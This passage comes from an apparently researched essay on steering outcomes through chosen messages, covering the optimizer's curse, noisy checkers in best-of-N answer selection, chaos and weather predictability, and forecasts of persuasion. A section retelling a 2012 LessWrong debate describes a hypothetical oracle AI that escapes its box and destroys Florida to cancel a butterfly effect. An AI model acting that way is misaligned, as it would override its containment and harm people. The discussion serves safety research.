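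Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and showed that it occurs even when each estimate is unbiased. The top score usually reflects both a good route and a lucky error. In the normal model, the top estimate overstates the true effect by a factor of 1/ρ², which is 4 at ρ = 0.5 and about 11 at ρ = 0.3.

The proof in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) compares the chosen option with the truly best one. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the best option's estimate. On average, the best option's estimate equals its true value, which is at least as high as the chosen option's true value. So the chosen option's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value.

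The curse is already large with few options. If three options have the same true value, the highest estimate overstates it on average by 0.85 standard deviations of the error, and with ten options by 1.54. The overstatement shrinks when the true values differ, because the best option then has the highest estimate more often. With true values of −1, 0 and 1 and errors of standard deviation 1, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time and still overestimates the chosen option by 0.54 on average. The original paper gave 0.22 for this case because of an error in its simulation, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.

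Their remedy is to mix each estimate with what one would have expected beforehand. The friend would multiply every estimated saving by ρ², which reduces the promised 65 minutes to 16. But this shrinks all the estimates by the same factor, so the same route still ranks first and the commuter saves no extra time. A 2026 statistics blog post, also titled *The optimizer's curse*, makes the same point, that the optimizer expects too much from decisions that are not themselves bad.

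Discounting favourable estimates can improve the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. Estimates for a road with few sensors should be discounted more, so a very favourable estimate for that road may fall below a good estimate for a well-measured one. Companies that test many versions of a product face the same problem when they estimate how good the winner is. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd et al., 2026) reports that a correction of this kind reduced bias more than existing methods did in evaluations at Meta.

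An error that all the options share doesn't affect the choice. If a navigation app underestimates the time on every road by ten minutes, the ranking stays the same. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) measures this effect in a planner that chooses how to divide a computing budget. On one mathematics benchmark, the planner's largest forecast error for any option averaged 11.1 percentage points. Most of that error was common to all options, so the option it chose was only 0.54 points below the best one available.

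For the same reason, ρ must measure how well the advisor ranks messages on a single occasion, not how well it predicts which occasions will go well.

### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

Under the normal model, having more messages to choose from always helps the advisor a little, however noisy the scores are. Normal errors are rarely very large, so a score far above the rest most likely comes from both a good message and an upward error.

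Suppose instead that the app shows the true saving on 999 routes in 1,000, but the remaining one has a broken sensor, which adds anything from hours to centuries to the estimated saving. If the friend chooses among 32 routes, all the sensors work on 97% of days, and he saves her 20 minutes on average. If he chooses among 1,024, they all work on only 36% of days, and the average saving falls to 12 minutes. With 32,768 routes, at least one sensor is always broken, so he sends her down the route whose sensor adds the most to the estimate, and she saves nothing on average.

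Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a study of AI systems trained to maximise a reward that contains errors. They model a score as the sum of a true value and an independent error, and examine how the average true value of options scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If the errors have sufficiently heavier tails than the true values, the average eventually falls back to that of an option picked at random. An extreme score is then almost no evidence of a high true value, because it is far more likely to come from one enormous error than from a large error added to a large true value. If the errors have tails lighter than an exponential, and the true values have no upper limit, the average grows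 without bound.

A larger message budget raises the winning score much as a higher threshold does. An advisor with heavy-tailed errors can therefore lose by considering more messages, and it would do better to ignore most of them. It could also discard implausibly high scores. This works for travel times, where the possible savings are limited, but it works badly where real effects are sometimes enormous, as in financial trading, because discarding high scores then removes the options that matter most.

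When Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models (models trained to score a language model's answers), the scores looked mostly light-tailed. That suggests light-tailed errors but doesn't settle the matter, and the theorem about unbounded gains also needs errors that are independent of the true values. Kwa and colleagues doubt that this holds in practice and give an example of what can go wrong. True values are normal with a standard deviation of 1. Options within one standard deviation of the average have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options have none. These errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value. Yet among extreme scores nearly all belong to middling options, because only middling options have errors, and so the true value never gets past 1. (The paper says that it falls to zero. The limit is in fact 1, since an option near the top of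 the middling range needs a slightly smaller error to reach the same score.)

### Experiments with many answers and one checker

We can measure the loss from a noisy choice directly with language models. A model writes many answers to the same question, and a checker picks one to submit. A perfect checker would succeed on every question with at least one correct answer, so the loss is the share of questions where the model wrote a correct answer but the checker picked a wrong one.

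Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, answer 128 competition mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. With 100 answers per problem, 82.9% of the problems had at least one correct answer, and with 10,000 answers 98.44% did. They tried three ways of picking an answer: taking the most common one, taking the one that a reward model scored highest, and taking a vote weighted by those scores. Going from 100 to 10,000 answers adds 6.6 bits to the message budget, but the largest improvement any of the three methods made in the share of problems answered correctly was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

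Voting levels off because rare correct answers can't win a vote. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that the accuracy of both plain and weighted votes converges to a limit that depends only on the models involved. But a checker could have recognised many of the correct answers by their reasoning. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the model's worked solutions that had reached the expected answer on easier problems, and found valid reasoning in more than 90%.

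Accuracy is also limited when a checker can only accept or reject answers. Suppose one answer in ten is correct, and a checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 90 correct ones and 45 wrong ones. If it submits an accepted answer at random, it is right two times in three, and generating more answers would not improve those odds. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reports this limit in programming tasks, where the checker was a set of tests that some faulty programs pass. Weaker models wrote such programs more often, so some of them could not match a single attempt by a strong model even with unlimited tries. When submitting a faulty program is penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

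Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, controlled the noise directly by randomly flipping some verdicts of a checker that knew the right answers. The checker judged 32 answers from a one-billion-parameter model to each of 512 school mathematics questions. Single answers were right 20.9% of the time. Picking with the perfect checker raised this to 77.2%, but with 10% of the verdicts flipped it was 53.1%, and with 30% flipped it was 28.7%. Across all the answers, those flip rates correspond to predictor correlations of about 0.74, which kept 57% of the possible gain, and 0.33, which kept 14%.

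With more recent models, a checker has less room to improve on the first attempt. Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, gave Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, five attempts at each of about 1,000 programming problems and repeated the experiment three times. The first attempt was right 72.33% of the time, and at least one of the five was right 84.07% of the time. Accuracy was 75.83% when the model picked among its own attempts and 80.47% when the picker could run the problem's published tests.

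| Experiment | Answers per problem | One answer | Checker's pick | At least one correct | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, best of three methods | 100 | 27% | 40.50% | 82.9% | 24% |
| Same | 10,000 | 27% | 41.41% | 98.44% | 20% |
| Hou, 10% of verdicts flipped | 32 | 20.9% | 53.1% | 77.2% | 57% |
| Hou, 30% of verdicts flipped | 32 | 20.9% | 28.7% | 77.2% | 14% |
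| Hu, model picks | 5 | 72.33% | 75.83% | 84.07% | 30% |
| Hu, published tests pick | 5 | 72.33% | 80.47% | 84.07% | 69% |

(The 27% for one answer comes from Iyengar, who reanalysed the data of Brown and colleagues.)

Better checkers close much of the gap on some tasks. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports that on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, a trained checker choosing among 32 answers picked a wrong one 3.1% of the time, compared with 24.7% for a majority vote. That result covers only puzzles where the model had produced both right and wrong answers. Iyengar tested Weaver, a 2025 system that combines the scores of many weak checkers. Picking Weaver's top-scored answer gave 86% to 93% accuracy on a set of mathematics problems as the number of answers rose from 4 to 64. But on graduate-level science questions accuracy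 was about 43%, which is worse than asking a single model to judge.

Asking more judges does not reliably help either, because they often make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the 11,015 wrong mathematics answers fooled at least six of eight judges. Taking a majority of nine verdicts instead of one changed the success rate by at most 0.3 points on the mathematics problems, but raised it by up to 4.8 points on the science questions. Likewise, an advisor that scores its messages several times will raise ρ only to the extent that its errors differ between scorings.

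Overlap loss also appears in these experiments. If all 128 competition problems had been equally hard, ten tries at each would have solved 96% of them. Ten tries actually solved 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. On a set of science questions, Hu found that all five answers agreed 87.54% of the time, and a perfect checker would have gained only 3.03 points. Letting a model pick the answer lost 1.68 points, because it replaced right answers with wrong ones more often than it replaced wrong answers with right ones.

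### Where the analogy with advice fails

A mathematics problem contains everything needed to find its answer, so a checker's errors come from a lack of skill or computing time, and more of either can remove them. Whether a message works depends on who reads it and what happens afterwards, and the advisor may be unable to learn some of those facts before choosing. The best results in the table also come from running the candidate programs before submitting one, whereas an advisor can't test a message by sending it and then take it back.

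These experiments could also understate how well noisy choice works. The candidates are all a model's attempts at the correct answer, so the wrong ones tend to be plausible, and a checker with similar training is likely to accept them. An advisor's message list need not contain so many plausible but wrong options. The base rates also differ. A model that is already right 27% of the time can improve by a factor of at most 3.7, while the steering factor for a one-in-10,000 target could reach the hundreds.

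A good enough checker doesn't need candidate answers, because it can solve the problem itself. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) measured this with questions about videos. As the checkers got better at answering alone, the candidates improved their results less and less, eventually by almost nothing. But an advisor that gets better at prediction still needs its list of messages as much as before, because it can only act by sending one of them.

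## Chaotic amplification and effects that cannot be foreseen

An advisor's predictions usually get worse as the target moves further into the future. When the friend texts "bridge", a traffic feed shows most of what decides whether the commuter catches the 8:10. But the same text changes where her car stirs the air, which could decide whether a storm forms several weeks later. One of his four possible texts might prevent the storm, but he can't learn which one from any feed.

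The atmosphere is chaotic, so small differences between its possible states grow roughly exponentially. Two states that start a tiny distance δ apart are about δ · e^(λt) apart after time t, until the gap reaches the limits of the system's range. A bounded system is chaotic if its growth rate λ, called the Lyapunov exponent, is positive.

This growth limits forecasts. If a forecaster measures the starting state with an error of δ and can tolerate an error of Δ, the forecast stays useful until δ · e^(λT) = Δ. Solving for T gives

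T = (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ).

If Δ is the typical distance between two random states, a forecast with error Δ is no better than the base rate, and T is the prediction horizon.

Suppose errors in a temperature forecast double every day, so that λ is ln 2, or 0.69 per day. A forecaster who starts with an error of 0.1 degrees and can tolerate an error of 3 degrees can forecast 4.9 days ahead. Each tenfold improvement in instrument accuracy adds 3.3 days, so the first extends the forecast to 8.2 days and the second to 11.6.

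A message also changes the state slightly, and this change grows at the same rate as the forecaster's error. Chaos therefore lets a tiny message alter everything that happens later, but it also makes the effects hard for the advisor to predict.

### The doubling map

We can calculate exactly how much steering survives in the doubling map, a very simple chaotic system. Its state is a number x between 0 and 1, which doubles at each step and loses any whole-number part (x → 2x mod 1). In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and the digit that crosses the point disappears. So 0.10110 becomes 0.0110, then 0.110, then 0.10. Small gaps between states double at each step, so λ is ln 2 per step.

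After n steps, the first k digits of the state are the ones that began in places n+1 to n+k. The target is a particular pattern in these k digits at step n, which puts x in an interval of width 2^−k. If the start is random, the base rate is 2^−k. The advisor chooses among 2^k messages, numbered from 0 to 2^k − 1, and message j shifts the start by j × 2^−(n+k).

For example, suppose the start is 0.10110 and the target is for the first two digits at step 3 to be 01. Without a shift, those digits would be 10. The advisor should add 3/32, which changes the start to 0.11001 and the state at step 3 to 0.01. An advisor that knows only the first four digits of the start can't tell whether to add 3/32 or 2/32, so it succeeds half the time.

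For every start, exactly one of the 2^k messages works. There is no overlap loss, and an advisor that knows all the digits always hits the target. Suppose instead that it knows the first b digits. By step n the system has dropped n of them, so b − n are left, and at most k of those matter. Each relevant digit that the advisor knows doubles its chance of success. Hence

steering = min(k, max(0, b − n)) bits.

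With a ten-bit message and 30 known digits, the advisor reaches the limit at every step up to 20, then loses one bit per step.

| Step at which the target lies | Relevant digits known | Chance of success | Steering in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or earlier | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| 22 | 8 | 25% | 8 |
| 25 | 5 | 3.1% | 5 |
| 28 | 2 | 0.39% | 2 |
| 30 or later | 0 | 0.098% | 0 |

The advisor can put the system wherever it wants at step 20, even though the largest shift is less than one millionth. If the target is at step 30, the 1,024 messages still lead to 1,024 different places, but the advisor has no reason to prefer any of them. Larger shifts would not help, because as far as the advisor knows, every position at step 30 is equally likely, and adding a fixed amount to all of them (wrapping round at 1) leaves them equally likely.

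At the start, the available shifts together cover a range of about 2^−n, and the advisor's error is about 2^−b. The advisor can steer only if the range is wider than the error, which means it must know the state more precisely than a single small push changes it. An advisor whose weather data describe the air in blocks tens of kilometres wide can't use the wake of a car to steer the weather.

Even an advisor that knew every digit of the starting state could predict only a limited number of steps ahead if random disturbances kept entering the system after it sent its message. A disturbance of size 2^−30 grows to full size in 30 steps, and no measurement of the starting state could have revealed it.

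### The sneeze and the hurricane

In 2012, users of LessWrong, a discussion forum, argued about whether such effects matter for AI safety. Stuart Armstrong had posted *The mathematics of reduced impact*, which looks for a penalty that would discourage an AI from changing the world much. The AI would forecast the world with and without its work, and would lose points for the difference between the forecasts. Armstrong warned against letting it estimate directly how different the two worlds would be. It might then be sure that its work would move a hurricane but have no idea where, and the estimated difference would be large.

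Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that butterfly effects would spread even from a sealed and sterilised box. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that the penalty depends on the AI's beliefs. Moving electrons may have large effects on the world, but it barely changes the probability the AI assigns to any particular event.

Yudkowsky answered with a story. Someone asks an oracle whether a program ever halts, and it says yes. Seeing the answer makes the person sneeze, which prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The oracle realises this, breaks out of its box and destroys Florida itself, in the way that most resembles a hurricane, to bring the world back to what it would have been.

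Christiano suggested treating the hurricane as the XOR of a million events, at least one of them random. The XOR of several yes-or-no inputs is yes when an odd number of them are yes, so changing any one input, including the sneeze, changes whether there is a hurricane. But if one of the other inputs is a fair coin flip, the chance of a hurricane is 50% with or without the sneeze.

A user called wedrifid replied that the effect is still real. In the story, the world with the sneeze has no hurricane and the world without it has one, and a "background probability" describes only what somebody doesn't know. wedrifid also corrected Christiano's claim that learning one input is informative only to someone with nearly perfect information about nearly all the others. Some information about each of the others is enough. Christiano answered that the benefit shrinks exponentially with the number of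 poorly known inputs, and that "not much" was a fair description of 2^−(one billion). wedrifid accepted this and took it as a measure of how hard it would be for even a superintelligence to predict a hurricane from a sneeze.

The shrinkage is easy to calculate. An advisor that guesses every input and combines the guesses gets the XOR right when it has misjudged an even number of inputs. If there are N inputs and it misjudges each independently with probability e, its guess is right with probability

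(1 + (1 − 2e)^N) / 2.

| Number of inputs | Each known at 99% | Each known at 99.9% | Each known at 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 56.6% | 90.9% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 56.8% | 90.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Suppose an advisor's one-bit message sets one input. If there are 100 other inputs, each of which the advisor predicts with 99% accuracy, it gets the result it wants 56.6% of the time. The base rate is 50%, so the steering factor is 1.13, or 0.18 bits out of a possible 1. With 1,000 other inputs, the factor exceeds 1 by about two parts in a billion.

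wedrifid's point concerns the outcome map, which really does have a different entry for each answer, so an advisor with perfect foresight could double the chance of a hurricane. Christiano's concerns an advisor that can't read the map. Armstrong's penalty uses the AI's own probabilities, so for that purpose Christiano is right, provided that the AI has no way to predict the effect.

The XOR is an extreme model of a hurricane, because some facts about storms are quite predictable. For example, warm seas make hurricanes more likely. But knowing this doesn't help the advisor steer, just as the radio report on whether any route was clear didn't help the friend. The sea is equally warm whichever answer the advisor gives.

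wedrifid then described a case in which an oracle could predict a large effect. The question is again whether a program halts, but this time a "yes" would prove a mathematical theorem. The researchers haven't noticed that the theorem would clear up a detail of applied physics, and that this would lead to a new technology for producing energy. From what it knows of psychology, anthropology and economics, the oracle expects the research to lead to one of three outcomes. Refusing to answer might be even worse, because it would tell the researchers how much the answer matters.

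The oracle in this case relies on a few facts about mathematics and on what researchers and companies usually do, so it doesn't have to track a million inputs. Small disturbances are unlikely to change these facts and habits. Yudkowsky congratulated wedrifid on the example, which he thought showed that one predictable butterfly effect defeats the hope that all such effects cancel out. Christiano's proposal counted only effects in the first hour, before anyone read the answer, and he was very doubtful that anything could prevent an AI from choosing a malicious answer.

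### Steering chaotic systems with small pushes

Some chaotic systems are predictable enough for a controller to exploit their sensitivity. In *Using chaos to direct trajectories to targets*, Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1990) showed how to steer such a system with a small change to one of its adjustable settings. Changes within a small limit at first lead to states that lie close together. Chaos stretches this group of states until part of it passes through the target, and the controller picks a change that leads to that part. Halving the limit delays arrival by only about the time a small difference takes to double. Numerical experiments confirmed their formula for the waiting time, and the method still worked with a little noise or small errors in the model.

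In one case in *Using chaos to target stationary states of flows* (1992), pushes brought a system close to its target in about 10 time units, when it would normally take 10^10. If the uncontrolled system has one chance in 10^10 of arriving in each time unit, its chance of arriving within ten units is one in a billion. Under the 2^k limit, getting there reliably would then take about 30 bits of steering. The controller must have had at least a billion different pushes or sequences of pushes to choose from, and enough information about the system to pick the right one.

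Kostelich, Grebogi and colleagues (1993) extended targeting to a rotor with two arms that receives regular kicks. Its state has four dimensions and it has two positive Lyapunov exponents, so errors grow in two directions at once. Steering between chosen states took as few as 12 steps on average, compared with 10,000 or more without steering. Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues (1992), in *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories*, reported the first experiment to apply targeting to a chaotic system in a laboratory.

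The controller needs a good model to find the right push. In *Exploiting Chaos to Control the Future*, Flake, Sun and Lee (1993) pointed out that the best-known method of controlling chaos requires considerable knowledge of how the system behaves. They trained one neural network to imitate an unknown system and another to control it. Learning a good enough model from data is feasible when a few numbers describe the whole state. The atmosphere has far more variables, and nobody can measure most of them.

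### How far ahead the weather is predictable

With a fixed λ, every tenfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast by the same amount of time, so the horizon formula sets no final limit on forecasts. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the atmosphere may have such a limit. Small eddies change faster than large ones, so an error in a small eddy soon ruins the forecast for that eddy and then spreads to larger ones. Measuring smaller and smaller eddies therefore extends the forecast by less and less time.

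The gains can add up to a finite total. Suppose an error needs five days to spread into the largest weather systems from systems half their size, and each earlier doubling in size takes 63% as long as the next one. (This ratio comes from a standard theory of turbulence, in which an eddy's turnover time grows as its size to the power 2/3.) Then even an error in an infinitely small eddy reaches the largest systems, and the forecast fails, after 5/(1 − 0.63) days, or about 13.5 days.

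The usual two-week limit on weather prediction is older than Lorenz's argument. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report in which errors in an early global atmospheric model doubled every five days. At that rate, an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks. They also cite critics who say that Lorenz's 1969 model leaves out processes that affect the real limit, as Lorenz later acknowledged. In more detailed simulations, the limit is about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

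Vonich and Hakim tried to extend the range of useful weather forecasts with GraphCast, a machine-learned model that predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses that prediction to forecast the next six hours, and so on. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they compared GraphCast's forecast with the weather that followed and repeatedly adjusted the starting state to reduce the error. At ten days, the average error was 86% lower than before the adjustments, and the smallest improvement was 77%. For 61 of the starting times, they used more precise arithmetic and ran longer forecasts, which remained useful for 27.5 days by a common standard.

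These adjustments depend on the weather that followed, which a forecaster doesn't yet know. Vonich and Hakim present the result as proof that such starting states exist, and leave open whether anyone could find them in time to make a forecast.

Some of the improvement also comes from compensating for GraphCast's faults. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, another machine-learned model, the average error four days ahead fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, which improved the forecasts about as much. A better forecast therefore doesn't show whether the starting state or the model was at fault. They then adjusted both together, but accepted a change to the starting state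 only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. This narrowed the gap between the two models' average improvements from 64% to 10%.

### Whether machine-learned models contain the butterfly effect

Lorenz's argument depends on very small errors growing very fast, and machine-learned models may not reproduce this growth. In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig tested Pangu-Weather by giving it almost identical starting states. In a physics-based model, the smallest differences grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two, so reducing them further gains little time. In Pangu-Weather, differences doubled about once a day however small they were, which is the kind of chaos the simple horizon formula describes.

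Vonich and Hakim found the same steady doubling in GraphCast and suggest that it may not be a defect. If errors in small eddies have only a weak effect on large weather systems, the real atmosphere could be predictable for a month at large scales. But the atmosphere would not be much easier to steer with small pushes, because the same weak link would also delay the large-scale effect of a push as small as a sneeze.

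Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, give a different explanation, that the training data leave out small and fast processes. They tested it on a simplified atmosphere, the Lorenz 96 system, with eight slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, learned a system with a Lyapunov exponent about eight times too small. A network trained on all the variables at every time step reproduced the exponent fairly well and showed fast early error growth similar to the real system's, but it was about seven times worse than the first network at forecasting the slow variables.

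The published versions of Pangu-Weather show a similar pattern. The version that moves ahead 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days but lacks the fast early error growth. The one-hour version's error growth is more like that of a physics-based model, but its forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days. Part of this loss could come from running the one-hour version 24 times as often, which lets more of its own errors accumulate. Hassanzadeh and colleagues don't claim that the one-hour version reproduces the real butterfly effect, and at the smallest scales its forecasts differ from one another by more than is physically possible.

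*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models that produce many possible forecasts instead of one. It compared 50 five-day forecasts from each model with 50 from the physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, all starting on the same date in June 2021. At scales of 4,000 kilometres and more, the models' forecasts drifted apart realistically. At about 400 kilometres, the forecasts from one model, NeuralGCM-ENS, began with less than a tenth of the expected variation and never reached the expected level. The other three models began with about as much variation as the atmosphere allows at that scale, so the test provides little evidence of how smaller errors would grow in them.

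These results matter for steering because an advisor choosing between two messages has to know how the weather after one would differ from the weather after the other. A model can predict large weather systems well by learning the average effect of small ones, but without realistic small-scale growth it may get this difference wrong even when its forecasts are excellent.

### Simulated weather control

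People have tried to change the weather without such precise predictions. Project Stormfury, for example, seeded hurricanes with silver iodide from aircraft to try to weaken them. The meteorologist Ross Hoffman proposed exploiting chaos by making much smaller interventions at carefully chosen times. A Japanese research programme now aims to reduce the intensity of heavy rainfall by 2050.

Much of the research uses toy models. In 2022, Takemasa Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun designed an experiment with Lorenz's 1963 model, three equations whose solution circles within one wing of a butterfly-shaped figure and switches to the other at irregular intervals. One run of the equations represents nature, and the controller's task is to keep it in one wing. The controller makes several forecasts from imperfect measurements and adds a small push whenever any of them crosses into the other wing. *Ensemble Kalman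 filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) also calculates the push from the forecasts, whereas Miyoshi and Sun fixed its size in advance.

*Quest for an efficient mathematical and computational method* (2024) applies this method to the Lorenz 96 system. Small, local, occasional pushes prevented extreme values without changing the system's long-run statistics. When the forecasts are too similar, the method underestimates how uncertain the future is and miscalculates its pushes.

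These controllers have two advantages over an advisor that sends one message. They forecast with the same equations that generate the simulated system, so their model has no errors, and they measure the system again between pushes. Their success shows that small pushes can have large effects under those conditions, but it doesn't show that anyone could choose the right push for the real atmosphere.

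More recent work moves towards realistic weather. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) calculates changes to the water vapour in the lowest layer of a simulated cyclone over two days and tracks the pressure at its centre, a measure of its strength. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) steers another toy model with very little energy and proposes "Weather Jiu-Jitsu", the use of small, well-timed pushes to divert dangerous weather. In the real atmosphere, a push would be a change in the heat that clouds release. The paper presents this as a hypothesis for real weather and suggests machine-learned weather models as a possible next step.

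*Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) takes that step for rainfall. It searches machine-learned models for changes to the present weather that would alter the rainfall forecast, because physics-based models take too much computing power to test many interventions quickly. But the changes it finds may depend on the model's errors. About two thirds of the improvement that Vonich and Hakim achieved in GraphCast at day four disappeared when they moved the same starting states to Pangu-Weather. An intervention could lose its effect in the same way in the real atmosphere. If the model lacks realistic small-scale growth, the search could also miss small pushes that would have worked.

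## Incomplete models of how people respond to messages

A message affects the world through the people who read it. When the friend texts "bridge", the commuter may take the bridge, or she may remember last week's jam there and choose the tunnel. Weather forecasters can start from the equations of fluid motion, but there are no comparable equations for how people respond to messages. An advisor has to infer their responses from past examples, which cover some messages and readers far better than others.

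### Forecasting an outcome and ranking messages

An advisor can misjudge an outcome badly and still rank the messages correctly, like the navigation app that was ten minutes off on every road. Suppose a charity can send one of four texts, which would lead 2%, 3%, 4% and 5% of readers to donate, and the advisor predicts 12%, 13%, 14% and 15%. It still picks the best text, so 5% of readers donate, compared with an average of 3.5% if the text were chosen at random.

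An advisor can also forecast the outcome almost perfectly without knowing which message to send. Suppose the charity has two texts. On average 20% of readers donate on paydays and 4% on other days, and half of all days are paydays. Each day one text raises the donation rate by a percentage point and the other lowers it by a point, and the better text changes unpredictably. An advisor that knows only when the paydays are will predict 20% or 4%. Its forecasts are always within a point of the donation rate and have a correlation of 0.99 with it. But it makes the same forecast for both texts, so it can't choose the better one more often than chance.

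Forecasting tournaments score predictions of events, so a good record in them is weak evidence that an advisor can rank messages. A model's skill at imitating survey answers is also weak evidence of this. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model on responses from 210 experiments. In studies it had not seen, its predictions matched the spread of people's answers 26% better than the same model's predictions without this training. A model can improve on this measure by learning how people usually answer such questions, even if it learns nothing about which wording affects them more.

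### Messages unlike any that people have tested

Suppose the charity has tested 100 letters and fitted a straight line that predicts a letter's effect from its length. The lengths average 100 words with a standard deviation of 20, and the effects scatter around the line with a standard deviation of σ. For a letter whose length is z standard deviations from the average, the standard error of the line is

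σ√((1 + z²)/100).

This is 0.1σ for a 100-word letter and about σ for a 300-word letter, whose length is ten standard deviations from the average. Even that holds only if the line stays straight at lengths the charity has never tried.

Most messages available under a large budget are very different from any that have been tested. A 12-word headline drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000 words has 10^36 possible versions, or about 120 bits. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones still far outnumber the 32,487 tests in the Upworthy Research Archive, a public collection of headline experiments from one news site.

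An advisor's scores for unusual messages contain the largest errors, so an advisor that trusts its raw scores will send such messages too often. It can discount those scores, as the friend did for roads with few sensors, but then it mostly sends familiar messages and gains little from the rest of its 2^k options.

There is little direct evidence on how much accuracy falls for unusual cases. *Simulating Public Opinion*, a comparison of language models with an older statistical method, describes a test in which GPT-4 predicted the outcomes of 319 published field experiments. It was correct about 78% of the time, but less often in studies of gender or non-Western settings. Thinner coverage in the training data could explain this, but those experiments may be harder to predict for other reasons.

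### Human forecasts

In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) asked political practitioners and members of the public to predict how persuasive 172 written messages would be. Both groups did barely better than chance, and the practitioners did no better than the public. Kalla concluded in AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* that people who write persuasive language for a living have fairly poor intuitions about what persuades.

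Behavioural scientists did no better at predicting gym attendance. *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021) compared 54 four-week programmes for getting gym members to exercise more. (Duckworth and Milkman (2022), in *A guide to megastudies*, define a megastudy as a massive field experiment with many treatments.) Of these programmes, 45% produced a statistically significant increase in weekly visits, ranging from 9% to 27%. The most effective one gave members a tiny reward for coming back after a missed workout. Impartial judges, including professors and 90 practitioners from behavioural science companies, failed to predict which programmes would work best.

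According to Timmerman Report's *Beware of the Expert Fallacy, But Don't Fall Into the Cynicism Trap* (2022), there were "no robust correlations" between the forecasts and the results, and the forecasts were 9.1 times too optimistic, though the optimism alone would not have harmed the ranking.

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) tested how hard people worked at a task under 15 treatments, some of which paid for output while others used psychological motivators, and asked 208 academic experts to forecast the results. The experts' average forecast was close to the actual results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. As a group, the experts also forecast the results more accurately than nonexperts did, but they were no better at ranking the treatments, which is the skill an advisor needs.

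### Language models and social science experiments

In 2024, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond to the materials from 70 survey experiments (*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*). They predicted 476 effects by comparing the simulated answers between conditions, and the predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects. The version published in 2026, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, adds 606 effects from 15 megastudies. For these, the correlations were lower, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

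The correlation was also high for studies that nobody had published or posted before the end of GPT-4's training data, so GPT-4 did not simply recall the results. But much of the correlation could come from differences between experiments, since some topics move people more than others. If 72% of the variation in effects lies between experiments, a forecaster who knows only each experiment's average effect reaches a correlation of 0.85 but has no basis for choosing between two treatments in the same experiment.

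Predictions within a single study avoid this problem. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) report a correlation of 0.89 between GPT-4's forecasts and the effects in a large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation was 0.87 for 119 human experts and 0.07 for GPT-3.5. But this was only one study, and it didn't test messages against each other.

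*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) guarded more strictly against models remembering the results. The models had no web access and read the plans for experiments whose results first appeared after the models' training cutoffs. Vivalt excluded papers whose findings anyone had disclosed earlier and asked the models to report any results they recalled. They recalled some results from the excluded papers but none from the remaining ones, which suggests that asking is of some use.

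GPT-6 Astra forecast 862 effects from 21 papers with a median error of 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for a forecast based on the average effect in the other papers. A model could do well on these measures by predicting that cash payments change behaviour more than reminders do, even if it couldn't predict which of two reminders works better.

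### Headlines and web pages

Headline tests are closer to the advisor's problem because the article stays the same and only the message changes. Between 2013 and 2015, Upworthy showed visitors randomly chosen headlines for the same article and counted the clicks. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026), a study from the company Sigmine, used the experiments in which at least one pair of headlines differed clearly in clicks. It tested whether language models could pick the winner from the pair with the clearest difference in each experiment. Random guessing would be right half the time.

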